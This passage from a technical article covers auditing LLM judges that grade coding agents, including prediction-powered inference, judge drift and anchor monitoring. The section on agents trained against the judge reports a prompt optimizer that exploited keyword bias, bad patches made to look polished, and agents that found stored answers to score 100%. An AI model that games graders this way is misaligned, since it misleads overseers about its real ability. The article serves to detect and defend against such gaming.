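Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each model compared, along with the difference between the indices. A large difference is a good reason not to apply the same correction to the models, but a small difference does not make it safe to do so. On mathematics questions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero for either judge, yet with one judge the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind a model with which it was almost exactly tied.

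### Combining new test results with the judge

A safer approach is to obtain new reference outcomes for the current agents and use the judge only to make them more precise. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. Both agents attempt every task, and the judge grades all of their patches. The team then obtains reference outcomes for a random sample of the tasks. The estimated gain is

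sample's true gain + λ × (judged gain on all tasks − judged gain on the sample)

Suppose tests show a gain of 4 points on the sample. The judge's scores show a gain of 7 points on the same sample but only 5 across all the tasks, which suggests that the sample happened to favor the new agent. With λ at 1, the estimate is 4 + (5 − 7) = 2 points. With λ at 0.2, it is 4 + 0.2 × (5 − 7) = 3.6 points.

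Because the sample is random, the judge's bias affects both terms in the brackets equally on average and cancels out, even if the judge favors one agent. The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that should make the estimate most precise, so an uninformative judge gets almost no weight.

Li simulated such audits for the 20 pairs of coding agents. With reference outcomes on 80 tasks, the average 95% interval for the gain had these widths:

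| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 14.9 points |
| Test results and judge, λ = 1 | 19.8 points |
| Test results and judge, PPI++ | 14.2 points |

The judge narrowed the interval by only 5%, and giving it full weight made the interval wider than using no judge. Choosing more of the tasks on which the judge's two verdicts differed did not help either, and the interval was 15.0 points wide.

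A judge's value in this method depends on ρ, the correlation across tasks between the judged gain and the true gain. At best, the judge multiplies the effective number of tested tasks by 1 / (1 − ρ²). The median ρ was 0.21, which gives a multiplier of 1.05, so 80 tested tasks with the judge are at best equivalent to about 84 without it. The correlation is low partly because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their outcomes differ help show which version is better, so the judge has to score those tasks correctly.

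Even a better judge would save little testing. Li considers two versions with success rates 5 points apart and different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference on a benchmark of 300 tasks, a team would need to test about 217 of them without a judge, or 202 with a judge whose ρ is 0.46. To detect the difference on future tasks in general, it would need 778 tasks without the judge or 613 with it, so a few hundred tasks are too few to settle close comparisons of this kind either way.

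Relying on the judge alone gives a precise estimate that may be wrong. The 95% intervals computed from its verdicts contained the gain measured by tests in only 80% of the 60 comparisons. In eight comparisons, the verdicts showed a significant improvement but the test results did not.

Prediction-powered estimates can also be inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other, about three times the true difference.

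### When the judge changes

A correction can also go out of date when the judge changes. A provider may replace the model behind a name without notice, or the team may upgrade. Sunkavalli measured how much severity changed between model versions on the same Portuguese essays. A positive number means the newer model gave higher scores.

| Change of judge | Shift out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
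| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts have no consistent direction, even within one model family, so a team cannot predict the next one. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average score would fall by 133 points even if the students' writing had not changed. Estimating a separate offset for each version from 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, but the error in any single use had a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

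A small set of anchors can detect most such changes. Sunkavalli had both versions score the same 20 essays and tested whether the average difference was zero. Because both versions score the same essays, differences in quality between essays cancel out. This check had at least an 86% chance of catching each of the four larger shifts, with false alarms about 5% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. Monitoring agreement with human scores was less sensitive. With 20 essays, it had a 77% chance of catching even the 133-point shift, and it would not have shown whether the new version was stricter or more lenient.

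Repeating an ordinary significance test every day would cause too many false alarms, because each test is another chance to be wrong. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026; not the Li of the patch study) measured this on simulated streams of graded chatbot answers. A standard test repeated after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Yitao Li's alternative starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets part of it on each new anchor score, for example that the judge has become stricter. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 100. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks. Five criteria and two directions of change require ten such series of bets, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

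The method needs many anchor scores to detect a small change. In one test, Yitao Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through each stream, which raised most of the average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five ordinary answers, the monitor detected the change in all 60 streams, typically after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four.

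The monitor also tracks the ordinary scores, to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product. A stricter judge lowers both the anchor scores and the ordinary scores, but too few anchor scores can lead to the wrong conclusion. In a test with a large artificial shift in the judge, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams with the smaller set of anchors, and in none with the larger set.

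### What fixed anchors miss

Yitao Li proves that only a change in the judge can affect the anchor results, because the anchors and their trusted scores stay the same. Anchors can therefore detect a new judge but not a new kind of mistake by the agent. In the worked case above, suppose the anchors are patches by the old agent. After the new agent arrives, the judge will still accept 90% of the good anchors and 30% of the bad ones, so the monitor will not raise an alarm even though the judge accepts 40% of the new agent's bad patches.

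The team needs reference outcomes for new patches from the current agent, because adding more old anchors would not help. It needs a new set after each substantial change to the agent's model, tools or instructions.

### Agents trained or selected against the judge

The old error rates are even less likely to hold when a team uses the judge's scores to improve the agent. Wahi ran loops in which a language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt and kept changes that scored better. In one loop, the agent reviewed documents for compliance problems, and a judge checked whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the rewriting model made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying problems.

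Wahi argues that a judge's leniency is dangerous in such a loop because an optimizer can exploit a consistent error. The danger depends on the leniency being uneven, since a judge that added one point to every patch would still rank the patches correctly. If the judge is lenient only toward tidy code with hidden faults, it rewards the agent for writing more such code.

In this hypothetical example, a judge accepts 90% of good patches, 10% of plainly bad patches and 60% of bad patches that look polished. Training makes the agent's bad patches look more polished but doesn't make more of its patches work.

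| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good patches | 60% | 60% |
| Plainly bad patches | 30% | 5% |
| Polished bad patches | 10% | 35% |
| Share of all patches accepted | 63% | 75.5% |
| False acceptance rate | 22.5% | 53.8% |
| Success rate, corrected with the old rates | 60% | 78.5% |

The judge has not changed, so fixed anchors would show nothing wrong. The apparent gain is 12.5 points in the raw acceptance rate and 18.5 points after the old correction, but the true gain is zero.

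Correcting the scores before using them for selection would not remove the incentive. Adding an offset or applying a linear correction with a positive slope leaves the patches in the same order, so the same patch is still selected.

Tuning the judge against anchors can also overfit. Wahi's team adjusted a code-quality judge until it agreed exactly with the reference scores on 80% of 15 code directories, but it agreed on 52% of the full set of 54. Anchors used to tune a judge can no longer be used to measure its accuracy.

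Holding some tasks back from the optimizer is a partial defense. On Wahi's largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 tasks the optimizer could use and by 10.5 points on the 19 it could not. The similar gains are evidence against memorization. But a language model graded the held-back tasks too, so a trick that fools the judge could have raised both figures.

Checks that no model can overrule are a stronger defense. In Wahi's system, simple rules reject a change that breaks the output format or tells the agent to read files, even if a language-model reviewer approves it. If a change passes these rules, the system reruns the evaluation and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen. Over about 50 rounds, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of which the reviewer had approved. One of those six cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

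Wahi also recommends including a case that no honest agent can pass. In one set of contract tasks, such a case exposed agents that had found stored answers on the machine. They scored 100%, compared with 68% when they couldn't reach the files. These observations come from one team using one model family, mostly on legal documents and often with fewer than 20 cases, so they show what can happen but not how often.

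For a coding agent, the closest equivalent of Wahi's final check is a set of tests that neither the agent nor its optimizer has seen. Weak tests can become a target of optimization, so developers should also read some of the patches that pass.

### A practical audit

A team can combine these methods into an audit that it repeats for each new agent:

1. **Define success first.** The judge's instructions and the reference outcome should describe the same standard. Otherwise the correction will treat a difference in standards as bias.
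2. **Have every judge grade the same patches.** The patches should come from all the agents under comparison, and each judge should grade them in new conversations without the authors' names. This crossed design can be cheap. Sunkavalli's audit of 12 essay judges took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460, though patches are often longer than essays.
3. **Test new patches from each new agent.** The team draws tasks at random and obtains reference outcomes for both the old and the new version on each one. Li suggests at least 40 tasks as a rough minimum, because intervals from 20 tasks were too narrow. The results give the new agent's own false acceptance and false rejection rates.
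4. **Rescore fixed anchors.** This should happen on a schedule and whenever the judge's model, prompt or rubric changes. If the judge's scores have shifted, the team estimates the correction again.
5. **Set the cut-off on corrected scores.** The team chooses it using half of the newly tested patches and counts the mistakes on the other half.

The last step matters because a cut-off that suited the raw scores may not suit the corrected ones. In the first table of this section, Judge C's corrected scores range only from 5.1 to 6.2, so none would pass a cut-off of 7. That is reasonable for a judge whose scores are so weakly related to correctness.

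Measuring a low false acceptance rate takes many failing patches. If a judge accepts none of 60 failing patches, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. An agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks produces 60 failures in 100 attempts, while one that succeeds on 75% needs 240. As agents improve, the team has to test more patches to measure this rate equally well.
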